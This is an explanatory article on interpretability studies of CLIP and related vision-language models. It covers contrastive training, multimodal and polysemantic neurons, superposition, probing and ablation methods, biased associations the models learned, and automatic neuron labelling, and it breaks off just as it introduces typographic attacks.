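# What Interpretability Studies Found Inside CLIP and Other Image-Text Models

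## How CLIP works and what counts as a concept inside it

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a neural network that scores how well a text fits an image. It has two encoders, one for images and one for texts, that each turn their input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training moves the vector of an image close to the vector of its caption. CLIP can sort photographs into categories even though it isn't trained on a fixed list of them. Many systems that answer questions about pictures use its image encoder to process the pictures. Since 2021, researchers have studied CLIP's internals to find out which visual concepts it represents, where in the network those concepts are, and whether the output depends on them.

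### Training on images and their captions

Radford and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts. In each training step, the image encoder produces one vector for each image in a batch of N pairs, the text encoder produces one for each text, and the training program compares every image with every text. Of these N² comparisons, N match an image with its own caption and the rest are mismatches. Training adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score high and the mismatches score low, which is why the method is called contrastive.

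The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle v_I, v_t\rangle}{\|v_I\|\,\|v_t\|}$$

Here v_I is the image vector, v_t is the text vector, and the numerator is their dot product. Vectors that point the same way score 1 and vectors at right angles score 0, whatever their lengths. CLIP multiplies each similarity by a learned factor (the inverse of the temperature) and applies a softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities that sum to one. The loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to its true caption. The same calculation is repeated for each text against all the images, and the final loss is the average of the two directions. A caption only has to fit its image better than the other captions in the batch do, so training favours information that distinguishes those captions.

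CLIP represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, called the joint embedding space. Much interpretability work on CLIP relies on this. The vector for a phrase such as "a red car" defines a direction in the space, and a researcher can measure how far an image vector, or some part of it, extends along that direction.

Zero-shot classification, the sorting of images into classes without any further training, uses the same comparison. The user writes one caption per class, and the answer is the class whose caption lies closest to the image. Suppose the image is a photograph of a dog and the multiplier is 100. With invented similarities, the result could look like this:

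| Caption | Cosine similarity | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.28 | 95% |
| A photo of a wolf. | 0.25 | 5% |
| A photo of a bus. | 0.17 | under 0.01% |

The similarities differ by only a few hundredths, but the multiplier turns that into a high probability for one caption. A small shift in the image vector, enough to raise the wolf caption's similarity by 0.04, would therefore reverse the classification. CLIP can only choose among the captions it is given, so it would still label a photograph of a fox as a dog, a wolf or a bus. Radford and colleagues use "A photo of a {label}." as their default template. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they combined 80 templates per class, and their best model reached 76.2% accuracy without training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

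### Inside the image encoder

CLIP models use one of two kinds of image encoder. One is a modified ResNet, a convolutional network. Its layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. Studies of the ResNet versions use "neuron" to mean one channel, read after the layer's non-linearity. An ordinary ResNet ends by averaging each channel over all positions, but CLIP's version uses attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image.

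The other encoder is a vision transformer, or ViT. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design. A ViT cuts an image of H by W pixels into patches of P by P pixels, which gives HW/P² patches, or 196 for a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, called an image token, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also uses one extra vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. By the last layer, the class token has gathered information from the patches, and its final state represents the whole image.

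Every layer of the transformer updates these tokens in two steps, first through attention and then through a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out a normalisation step, the updates are

$$\hat{Z}^{l}=Z^{l-1}+\text{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1}),\qquad Z^{l}=\hat{Z}^{l}+\text{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})$$

where Z^l holds all the tokens after layer l. Each step adds its result to what was there before. The name for this running sum is the residual stream.

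Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over all tokens and adds the weighted sum of their transformed vectors to that token's vector. The MLP processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to a larger width, applies a non-linear function to every entry and maps the result back to the original width. A neuron is one entry of the wider vector after the non-linear function. The "Large" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and 4,096 neurons, for a total of 384 heads and 98,304 neurons. Its residual stream is 1,024 numbers wide.

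At the end, CLIP multiplies the class token by a matrix that carries it into the joint embedding space. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the image vector is a sum of one starting term, one term per attention layer and one per MLP, and each of these terms lies in the same space as the captions. (Normalisation complicates the sum, but for a fixed image researchers can fold it into the terms.)

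### From encoder to a model that writes

A generative vision-language model (VLM) can generate text, which CLIP alone cannot do. It connects an image encoder to a language model through a projector, a small network that converts image tokens into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA this way in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, using a CLIP vision transformer and the language model Vicuna. Their projector is a single matrix W that turns each patch vector z into h = Wz. The language model processes the converted image tokens and the words of the question as one sequence, then generates its answer token by token.

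Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained it together with the language model. They never changed CLIP's weights, so any information LLaVA gets from a picture must be in the vectors CLIP learned to produce through contrastive training. But LLaVA takes the patch vectors from before CLIP's last projection. These vectors are not in the joint embedding space, so a caption's direction in that space can't be used directly to interpret them, and studies of VLMs need other ways to interpret image tokens.

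Later systems keep this layout but change its components. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes LLaVA-1.5 as using a CLIP encoder that splits a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches, with a two-layer MLP as the projector. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patch vectors down to 256 before the projector. Each of its image tokens therefore covers sixteen patches. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder starts from CLIP-style training and is then updated along with the language model, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

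Many recent VLMs have also replaced CLIP with a successor. SigLIP scores each image-text pair separately with a sigmoid function, whereas CLIP's softmax compares a whole batch, and SigLIP2 adds further training objectives (*The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, 2026). SigLIP2 also has no class token and instead uses an attention layer to pool the patches at the end (*Modernising the Compressed-Domain Video Captioner*, 2026). The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one VLM that uses SigLIP2. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders inside VLMs, and SigLIP2 variants hold the top nine places. Findings about CLIP's neurons or class token are therefore evidence about LLaVA's image encoder, but for many newer systems they are only a reason to look for something similar.

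### Where a concept could sit

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different instances or contexts. Examples include "a dog" and "the colour red". The definition also covers units that people have no word for. Most research has looked for concepts that people can name, and a method that labels parts of CLIP from a list of phrases can find only those.

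The simplest place to look for a concept is a single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason this might work. The non-linearity in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which encourages training to align concepts with individual neurons. The residual stream lacks this pressure, because one could rotate all its vectors and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, which would change the coordinates without changing what the model computes.

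An attention head is a larger unit that outputs a vector, so it can represent a family of related concepts. For example, in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) found a head in one CLIP model whose output varies along directions that match descriptions of colours.

The most general candidate for a concept is a direction in activation space, the space of all the vectors a layer can produce. If dog has direction w₁ and grass has direction w₂, then a picture with both gives roughly x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, where x₁ and x₂ measure how strongly each is present. A neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues consider well supported. They call such units features but admit that they have no definition of a feature they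 are confident about. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to influence what the model does about it. They add that a direction that meets both requirements may be only one of several places where the model represents the same concept.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons are monosemantic, which means that they respond to one concept. Many others are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons a less obvious unit of study. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) reports CLIP neurons that combine, for example, ships and cars.

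Superposition is the leading explanation for why a single neuron can respond to several concepts. An n-dimensional space has at most n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can have vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them, and at least some neurons must then help represent several concepts. The interference stays low as long as few concepts occur at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states this condition as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features.

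Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small networks. They trained one to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When all five features were usually present, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 causes interference of cos 72°, about 0.31, on each neighbour. It also registers at −0.81 on the two far directions, but the ReLU removes those negative values.

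These were toy networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons like those in CLIP, but they could have other causes. The hypothesis led researchers to look for concepts in directions instead of neurons, and to use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations.

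### What observation, probes and interventions can show

Suppose a researcher runs many images through CLIP, records one neuron's responses and finds that the twenty strongest all come from pictures of dogs. This method, called observation, led to the discovery of CLIP's multimodal neurons, which respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. It shows what a neuron responds to most strongly, but weaker responses may have quite different causes, and the rest of the network may not use the neuron at all.

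A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and learns to predict some property, such as whether the image contains a dog. If it succeeds on new images, the activations contain information about that property, even if no single unit displays it. Researchers prefer linear probes because a more complex probe may construct features that the model never uses, a risk Belinkov (2021) discusses in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that even a linear probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

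Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured how far the two can come apart. They worked on BERT, a text-only model that predicts words from context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed from BERT's vectors the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than guessing the commonest label. Then they let BERT predict words from the cleaned vectors. As a control they removed the same number of random directions. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

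| Property | Probe | Commonest-label guess | Words, intact | Words, property erased | Words, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe could detect where phrases start, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the network may already have used it, so the result applies only to the layer they tested. Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech information did cause damage, but it removed 585 directions, and losing 585 random directions accounts for a little under half of that damage. A probe on an image-text model may likewise find information that the model doesn't use. This applies even to probes that predict object hallucination,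 the mention of an object that is not in the picture.

To show that a model uses a concept, a researcher has to intervene on the model. In ablation, researchers remove a component and measure how much worse the model performs. Replacing the component's output with zero can push the model into a state that no image produces, so many studies use mean-ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a dataset. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only what varies from image to image. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated all the MLPs of a CLIP ViT-L/14 at once, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%.

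The experiment replaced only the MLPs' direct effect, the part that each MLP adds to the output without passing through later layers. The later attention layers still received the MLPs' real outputs, so the result doesn't show that the MLPs do nothing. A small loss can also be misleading because several neurons may encode the same concept, and because other parts of a network can make up for a missing one, which is called self-repair. A large loss may come from general damage, and random controls like the one in the BERT study test for this.

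Editing goes further than ablation. The researcher strengthens, weakens or replaces an activation and checks whether the output changes as predicted, for instance whether a caption stops mentioning a dog but otherwise stays the same. A successful edit is good evidence that the model uses the activation for that concept, but it isn't a complete account of the concept, since other pathways may carry it too. Barez and colleagues also caution that an edit that works on one model and task may fail on another.

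## Observing what single neurons in CLIP respond to

Researchers reported neurons in CLIP that respond to the same person in photographs, drawings and writing. Neuroscientists had described similar neurons in the brain sixteen years earlier. Observing what a neuron responds to works in much the same way for a brain and for a network.

### Neurons in the human brain

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures triggered a response in a unit, meaning one neuron or a few that the electrode could not separate. Soon afterwards, they showed three to eight different pictures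 of each person or thing that had triggered a response.

Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded to different views of the same person, building, animal or object. One unit fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It fired very weakly or not at all for the other 80 pictures, some of which showed her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a unit responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to other actresses dressed as Catwoman. The images of Berry and her written name share no obvious shape or colour. Eight of the 132 units responded to both a subject and its written name.

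Results like these revived an old idea from neuroscience, the "grandmother cell", a neuron that represents only one person or thing. Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected that interpretation. Some units responded to two different people, and a session of about half an hour could cover only a tiny part of what a person can recognise. If each neuron responded to only one subject, the researchers would probably not have included that subject among their hundred or so pictures. They found a match so often that each neuron probably responds to several subjects. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a review of this research, reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*.

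### How to examine a neuron in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported such neurons in CLIP. They studied four ResNet versions of the image encoder, most closely a mid-sized one called RN50x4, and concentrated on the last convolutional layer, just before attention pooling. One neuron in that layer responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". They contrast it with a neuron in Inception v1, an older network trained to classify photographs, that responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text. This single comparison doesn't show that older networks lack multimodal neurons, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that some may have gone unnoticed.

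Researchers used four main tools to study single neurons in CLIP. The simplest was to collect the images that activated a neuron most. Another was to draw English words as images and list the words that activated the neuron most. The image encoder receives only pixels, so a neuron that responds to both photographs of spiders and the drawn word "spider" has to depend on some ability to recognise written words.

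The third tool, feature visualization, creates a new image instead of searching for an existing one. A program starts with an arbitrary image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. After many repetitions, the image contains patterns that strongly activate the neuron. If a neuron responds to several kinds of image, the program may blend them into nonsense or show only one.

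Goh and colleagues therefore developed a faceted version, which steers the image towards a chosen theme such as faces, buildings or nature. They split the network at an early layer. The function g turns an image x into that layer's activations, and f turns those activations into the activation of the neuron under study. They trained a linear probe, with weights w, to distinguish images of the theme from ordinary images by their early-layer activations. The program then searches for the image that maximises

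$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The first term is the neuron's activation, as in ordinary feature visualization. In the second, the gradient ∇f measures how much each early activation affects the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies the activations and the gradient entry by entry. The probe's weights then give a higher score to entries that both affect the neuron and fit the theme. For an emotion neuron and the face theme, this produces a face with the matching expression. Because the formula already favors faces, the result shows which face the neuron responds to most, but isn't evidence that it responds to faces more than to other things.

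The fourth tool covers the whole range of a neuron's activations. The researchers divided the range, from most negative to most positive, into equal steps and collected a fixed number of images for each step. They had to search millions of images to fill the extreme steps. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. The resulting plots estimate the share of images in each category at each level of activation. According to the article's list of contributions, Nick Cammarata labelled the more than 1,500 images behind these plots. He chose the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind, so he knew the expected answer when he labelled the images.

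### The kinds of neuron in CLIP's last layer

Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, although each of the things they responded to made sense on its own, and 6% remained unexplained. The article sorts a larger, hand-picked selection into families, among them these:

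| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| People | Jesus Christ: crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him, his written name |
| Regions | Northern Hemisphere: bears, moose, conifer forest, the top third of a world map |
| Emotions | Surprise: faces, even when mostly covered, and the slang "OMG!" |
| Colours | Yellow: the colour itself and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
| Times | A season, a day, a year or a whole era |
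| Counting | Several copies of the same person or thing |
| Typography | Strings of letters such as "-ing", in various fonts and rotations |

Other families of neurons respond to religions, brands, holidays, art styles and fictional worlds. Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own, and the network represents them through a combination of neurons.

Donald Trump is the only person for whom "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports a neuron in every CLIP model examined. The researchers labelled about 650 images to study the one in RN50x4. Of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. They also searched the web for photographs of people giving speeches and compared how strongly each person's photographs typically activated the neuron. Trump's activated it most, and those of associates such as Mike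 Pence and Steve Bannon activated it less.

Some images gave the Trump neuron a negative value. The labelled set contained only four images about black or gay rights, but all four had strongly negative values, so the researchers collected ten more on each subject. These had values roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. The negative values show which image content lowers the neuron's input, but they exist only before the ReLU. Later layers receive a zero, as they do for any other image that leaves the neuron inactive.

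Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, to architecture, clothing, wildlife and faces, and often to the right part of an unlabelled world map. To count them, Goh and colleagues looked at the five drawn words that activated each neuron most. All five were geographic for 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5% of the layer. This count misses cases such as a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey". Allowing for these, they estimated about 4%, and up to 8% on a looser definition. The regions that have neurons vary between models. Every model had one for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom, and they suggest that a Europe neuron fills that role in those models.

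One of the Africa neurons responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium-strength activations are far more common, and those came mostly from pictures of people of African descent. Looking only at the images that activated the neuron most strongly would suggest that it detects just national symbols.

### How neurons combine

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. To find out how the model matches pictures with the rarer words, Goh and colleagues simplified the last step of the network. If one ignores the uneven weights of attention pooling, the score for an image I and a text t takes the form

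$$\text{score}(I,t)\approx\frac{x_I^{\top}W x_t}{\|x_I\|\,\|x_t\|}$$

where x_I lists the activations of the last-layer neurons, x_t is the text vector and W is a fixed matrix. For any phrase, the product Wx_t is a list with one weight per neuron, and a large positive weight means that the neuron counts in favour of the phrase.

The researchers calculated these weights for sentences like "i am feeling bored", using a long list of emotion words. They then used a sparse classifier, which keeps as few neurons as possible, to find the neurons that best distinguish each emotion from the others. This produced short sums of neurons, such as relaxed + grumpy for "bored", success + grumpy for "jealous", celebration + shock for "surprised", and soft smile + heart − sickness for "intimate". Neurons for objects also contribute, such as a lightning neuron for "powerful" and a painting neuron for "creative".

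The names in these sums are labels that the researchers gave to the neurons, and they removed by hand any neurons that responded to pairs of letters. For each sum, they tested only the neuron with the largest weight. They raised its activation while the encoder processed a blank image and confirmed that the score for the emotion word rose. Later studies measured the effects of individual neurons on CLIP's output more systematically.

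For ImageNet, Goh and colleagues trained another sparse linear classifier on the last-layer neurons, with an average of three neurons per class. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images, which is low by current standards but high for so few neurons per class. Related classes shared neurons. For example, a bird neuron supported albatross, magpie and bald eagle, and another neuron supported guitars, violins and banjos. The researchers thought this sharing roughly matched ImageNet's hierarchy of categories, which CLIP never received in training. But the classifier was trained on ImageNet's labels, and as with any probe, CLIP may not use the same neurons for its own zero-shot classification.

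### Biased associations

Several of the combinations reflect prejudice. The neurons that support "accepted" include an LGBT neuron. Those for "confident" include one for overweight people, and those for "pressured" include one for Asian culture. One neuron responds to images of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror" and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". An immigration neuron responds to Latin America.

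To check whether the link between terrorism and Islam went beyond one neuron, the researchers compared the activations of the whole layer. They took the activations for an image of each word and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words, because all these images show black letters on a white background and the encoder gives them similar activations. Before the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. The similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" after the subtraction is 0.52, higher than for any other word they tried that doesn't contain "terror". This figure describes how CLIP represents written words inside images, not how it would caption a photograph of a Muslim person, although an association this strong is a good reason to test that.

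The same subtraction gives ordinary word associations. The nearest neighbours of "France" include "French", "Paris" and "Notre", and those of "xbox" include "Gaming" and "Nintendo". A positivity neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", even though the developers had filtered the training data for English. The researchers found no word in a non-Latin script that the model connected with its meaning. Chinese or Arabic writing only activates the neuron for the corresponding region.

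These neurons react so strongly to text that sticking a written label on an object can change how CLIP classifies it. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack.

### Conjoined neurons

Polysemantic neurons in CLIP often respond to concepts that are only superficially similar. Goh and colleagues call these neurons conjoined. One responds to the similar-looking words "Philadelphia", "Philippines" and "Philip", and also to pictures connected with each of them. Another responds to Christmas and to buttocks, probably because of "Santa" or some other overlap in how the words look, though Goh and colleagues don't settle on a cause. A third responds to actors and velociraptors.

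The simplest form of superposition does not explain why the concepts in one neuron would have similar names. The researchers offer several guesses. The neuron may have formed early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart, or the words may still be hard to distinguish in some images, such as those with very large type. Storing such concepts together may also be efficient. With so many words and images to choose from, some overlaps could be coincidence.

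### What the strongest images leave out

A high share of Trump images at the top of the range shows high precision, the proportion of strong activations that fit the label. It doesn't show recall, the proportion of Trump images that activate the neuron strongly. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 pictures of Trump and the neuron exceeds 30 standard deviations on 100 images, of which 90 show Trump. Precision is 90%, but recall is only 9%. The 910 missed pictures would be near zero among a huge number of unrelated images, where a plot of categories by activation level can't reveal them. Goh and colleagues point out this limit. Their comparison of people giving speeches partly addresses it, because it starts from the person and measures the activation, but it covers only one kind of photograph.

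Weaker activations may also matter more to the network than the strongest ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. The images that produce lower activations are often very different from the top images, which don't reliably predict them. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which would suit the Africa neuron better than a single name.

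Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to any method that collects the images above a cutoff. When strong activations are rare, most of the images that pass will lie just above the cutoff, so a small change in it can replace many of them and suggest a different meaning. Feature visualization has the opposite weakness, since it can reach very high activations with images unlike any photograph. Their alternative keeps all natural images but gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its activation:

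$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here p(x) is how common image x is in nature, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how strongly activation counts. In an artificial two-dimensional example, at the middle of three settings, a slight change in the target activation altered the weighted distribution about half as much as it altered the distribution with a cutoff. The test on a real network used DINOv3, an encoder that learns from images without captions, so it is still unknown how much the choice of cutoff has distorted descriptions of CLIP's neurons.

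A Barack Obama neuron also responds to Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron also responds to pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues compare such a neuron to a topic, which covers a main subject and, more weakly, whatever tends to appear with it. They did not claim to have found grandmother neurons. The researchers also chose the families by hand, so any estimate of how often neurons are this clear has to come from the sample of 50. The same team inspected those neurons and decided what counted as interpretable.

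### Labelling neurons automatically

Inspecting thousands of neurons by hand takes too long, and it leaves the labels to the researcher's judgement. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the work for networks that predate CLIP. They assembled a dataset, Broden, in which people or programs had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, in most cases pixel by pixel. For each neuron k they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. The region above the threshold, M_k, is then the neuron's guess at where something is, and its overlap with the labelled region L_c of a concept c gives a score called intersection over union:

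$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

A neuron counts as a detector of the concept if the score exceeds 0.04. The threshold on activations limits how high the score can go, so this cutoff is less lenient than it looks. If a concept covers 5% of the image area and the neuron marks only 0.5%, the score is at most about 0.1, even if everything the neuron marks lies within the concept. A high score would require the neuron to mark most of the concept's area, so unlike inspecting the top images, this measure also depends on recall.

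Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels for neurons in AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For the neurons people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. The method can't find a concept that isn't in Broden.

The same study tested whether single neurons are worth labelling. The researchers randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Individual neurons therefore line up with nameable concepts far more often than random directions do. Goh and colleagues had the same impression of CLIP but reported no measurement.

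Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for labelled images by letting CLIP do the labelling. Their method works in three steps:

1. CLIP compares every image in a collection with every phrase in a list of concepts, which gives each concept one score per image.
2. The network under study processes the same images, which gives each of its neurons one average activation per image.
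3. The neuron gets the name of the concept whose scores best match its activations.

Plain cosine similarity works badly in the last step, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the neuron. The version that worked best favours concepts that fit the strongly activating images and penalises concepts that fit images in general. It can label all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes.

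A classifier's output neurons can be used to test the method, because the correct label for each is the name of its class. On a network that recognises places, the method named 58% of the output neurons exactly, compared with 44% for Network Dissection with the same images and concepts. Accuracy depends heavily on the list of phrases used. For a network trained on ImageNet, the average similarity between the chosen label and the true class name was 0.42 with Broden's concepts, 0.53 with the 20,000 most common English words and 0.97 with the ImageNet class names themselves. Hidden neurons have no known correct name, so people judged the labels for 500 chosen at random, and found them a good match in 65.5% of cases on average.

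These results come from networks other than CLIP. If researchers use CLIP to label CLIP's own neurons, the same confusion can affect both a neuron's responses and its label. For example, a neuron that responds to the written word "pizza" could get the label "pizza" because CLIP also gives images of the word a high score for the food. The label would then not show whether the neuron responds to the word or the food.

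The scores that rank such labels need checking too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests how various scores react to missing or extra concept labels. A score can pass these tests and still be poor. Some scores fail because the data is imbalanced, with a concept appearing in few images, as most concepts do in any large collection.

### Whether people can predict a neuron's response

A person who understands a neuron should be able to predict which new images activate it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with more than 1,900 online participants and nine networks, including a CLIP ResNet-50 and a CLIP ViT-B. They sampled about 84 neurons from each network by randomly choosing a layer and then a neuron within it. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that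 activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would give 50% correct. Thirty people judged each neuron.

With natural images as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, and results differed little among the nine networks. The CLIP encoders were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1), a much older and smaller network. Images made by feature visualization helped less than natural images in every network where the researchers tested them. The researchers had no accepted way to make these images for vision transformers, and they did not test the faceted version of feature visualization that Goh and colleagues used.

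The 80% comes from an easy task. The two new images were the ones that activated the neuron most and least in all of ImageNet, so a crude cue such as "outdoors" could be enough to pick the right one. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on the CLIP ResNet-50 and an ordinary ResNet-50 with less extreme images. At the 99th percentile of activation, which is still a very strong response, accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and nearly to chance with feature visualizations. Accuracy fell further at the 95th percentile. The neurons people understood best in the easy task were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one.

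This gives some reason to doubt the figure of 76% interpretable neurons, which rests largely on strong activations. But the two results are not directly comparable, because Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons from many layers, while Goh and colleagues looked at the last convolutional layer. That layer is probably where CLIP's neurons are easiest to interpret, since later layers were clearly easier than earlier ones in both CLIP encoders. This pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet alone.

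### Abstract concepts in vision transformers

Researchers found the multimodal neurons in ResNet versions of CLIP. Ding, Ma and colleagues studied a vision transformer version in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), asking how it recognises abstract concepts such as "angry", which have no fixed appearance. They proposed that the network recognises such a concept through something concrete that stands for it, such as fire. The emotion sums had already suggested something similar, with lightning as part of "powerful".

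Ding and colleagues collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract words. Because single neurons are often polysemantic, they studied the units of a transcoder instead. A transcoder is a network that receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output, but with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 49,152 units per layer, with 1,024 active at once. They labelled each unit by comparing its activations with a language model's list of what each icon showed.

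They then traced the score for the correct word backwards. The influence of unit s on a later unit t is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\cdot\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

that is, the activation of s multiplied by how sensitive t is to it. Starting from the score, each unit passes its share of the credit back to earlier units in proportion to their positive influence. Units for colours and simple shapes received the most credit throughout, and units for objects, abstract ideas and text gained a larger share in later layers. Most of the credit went to the early and middle layers.

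Icons that consisted mainly of the written word took a separate route, from simple visual features directly to text features. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which learns from images alone, so training on captions probably contributes to it. The separate route is compatible with multimodal neurons, since pictures and written words could still activate the same neuron near the end.

To check whether the concrete concepts stood for the abstract ones, three people judged 300 of the strongest links. Among the links on which a majority agreed, the concrete concept had a specific relation to the abstract word in 74.6%, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired concepts with the wrong words. In 45.6%, the concrete concept stood for the abstract one within the same situation, as fire does for anger. The strength of a link was barely correlated with how often the two words occur together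 in training captions (average correlation about 0.07).

The labels may make the units seem more specific than they are. A unit could receive a label only if the language model had listed that concept for the icon, so a unit that responds to both red things and circles would be labelled "red" whenever the icon contained no circle. The interventions do not depend on these labels. Ding and colleagues added random noise to the units on the strongest paths, which together accounted for half of the credit, and the probability of the correct word fell about sevenfold at one of the higher noise levels. The same noise on randomly chosen units had a far smaller effect, so CLIP does use the units on these paths to recognise the icons. However, icons are designed to be read through familiar symbols, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether CLIP recognises anger in an ordinary photograph in the same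 way.

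## Controlled tests with written words and pictured objects

If a CLIP neuron responds to both spiders and the written word "spider", the network may represent the word and the animal the same way, or it may still represent them separately almost everywhere outside that neuron. Researchers have tested this by controlling the encoder's input, for instance by adding a word to a photograph and changing nothing else.

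### Typographic attacks

Goh and colleagues first tried typographic attacks by hand, putting wrong labels on everyday objects such as an apple. The idea came from Alec Radford, who developed CLIP and was the first to notice that it was learning to read.

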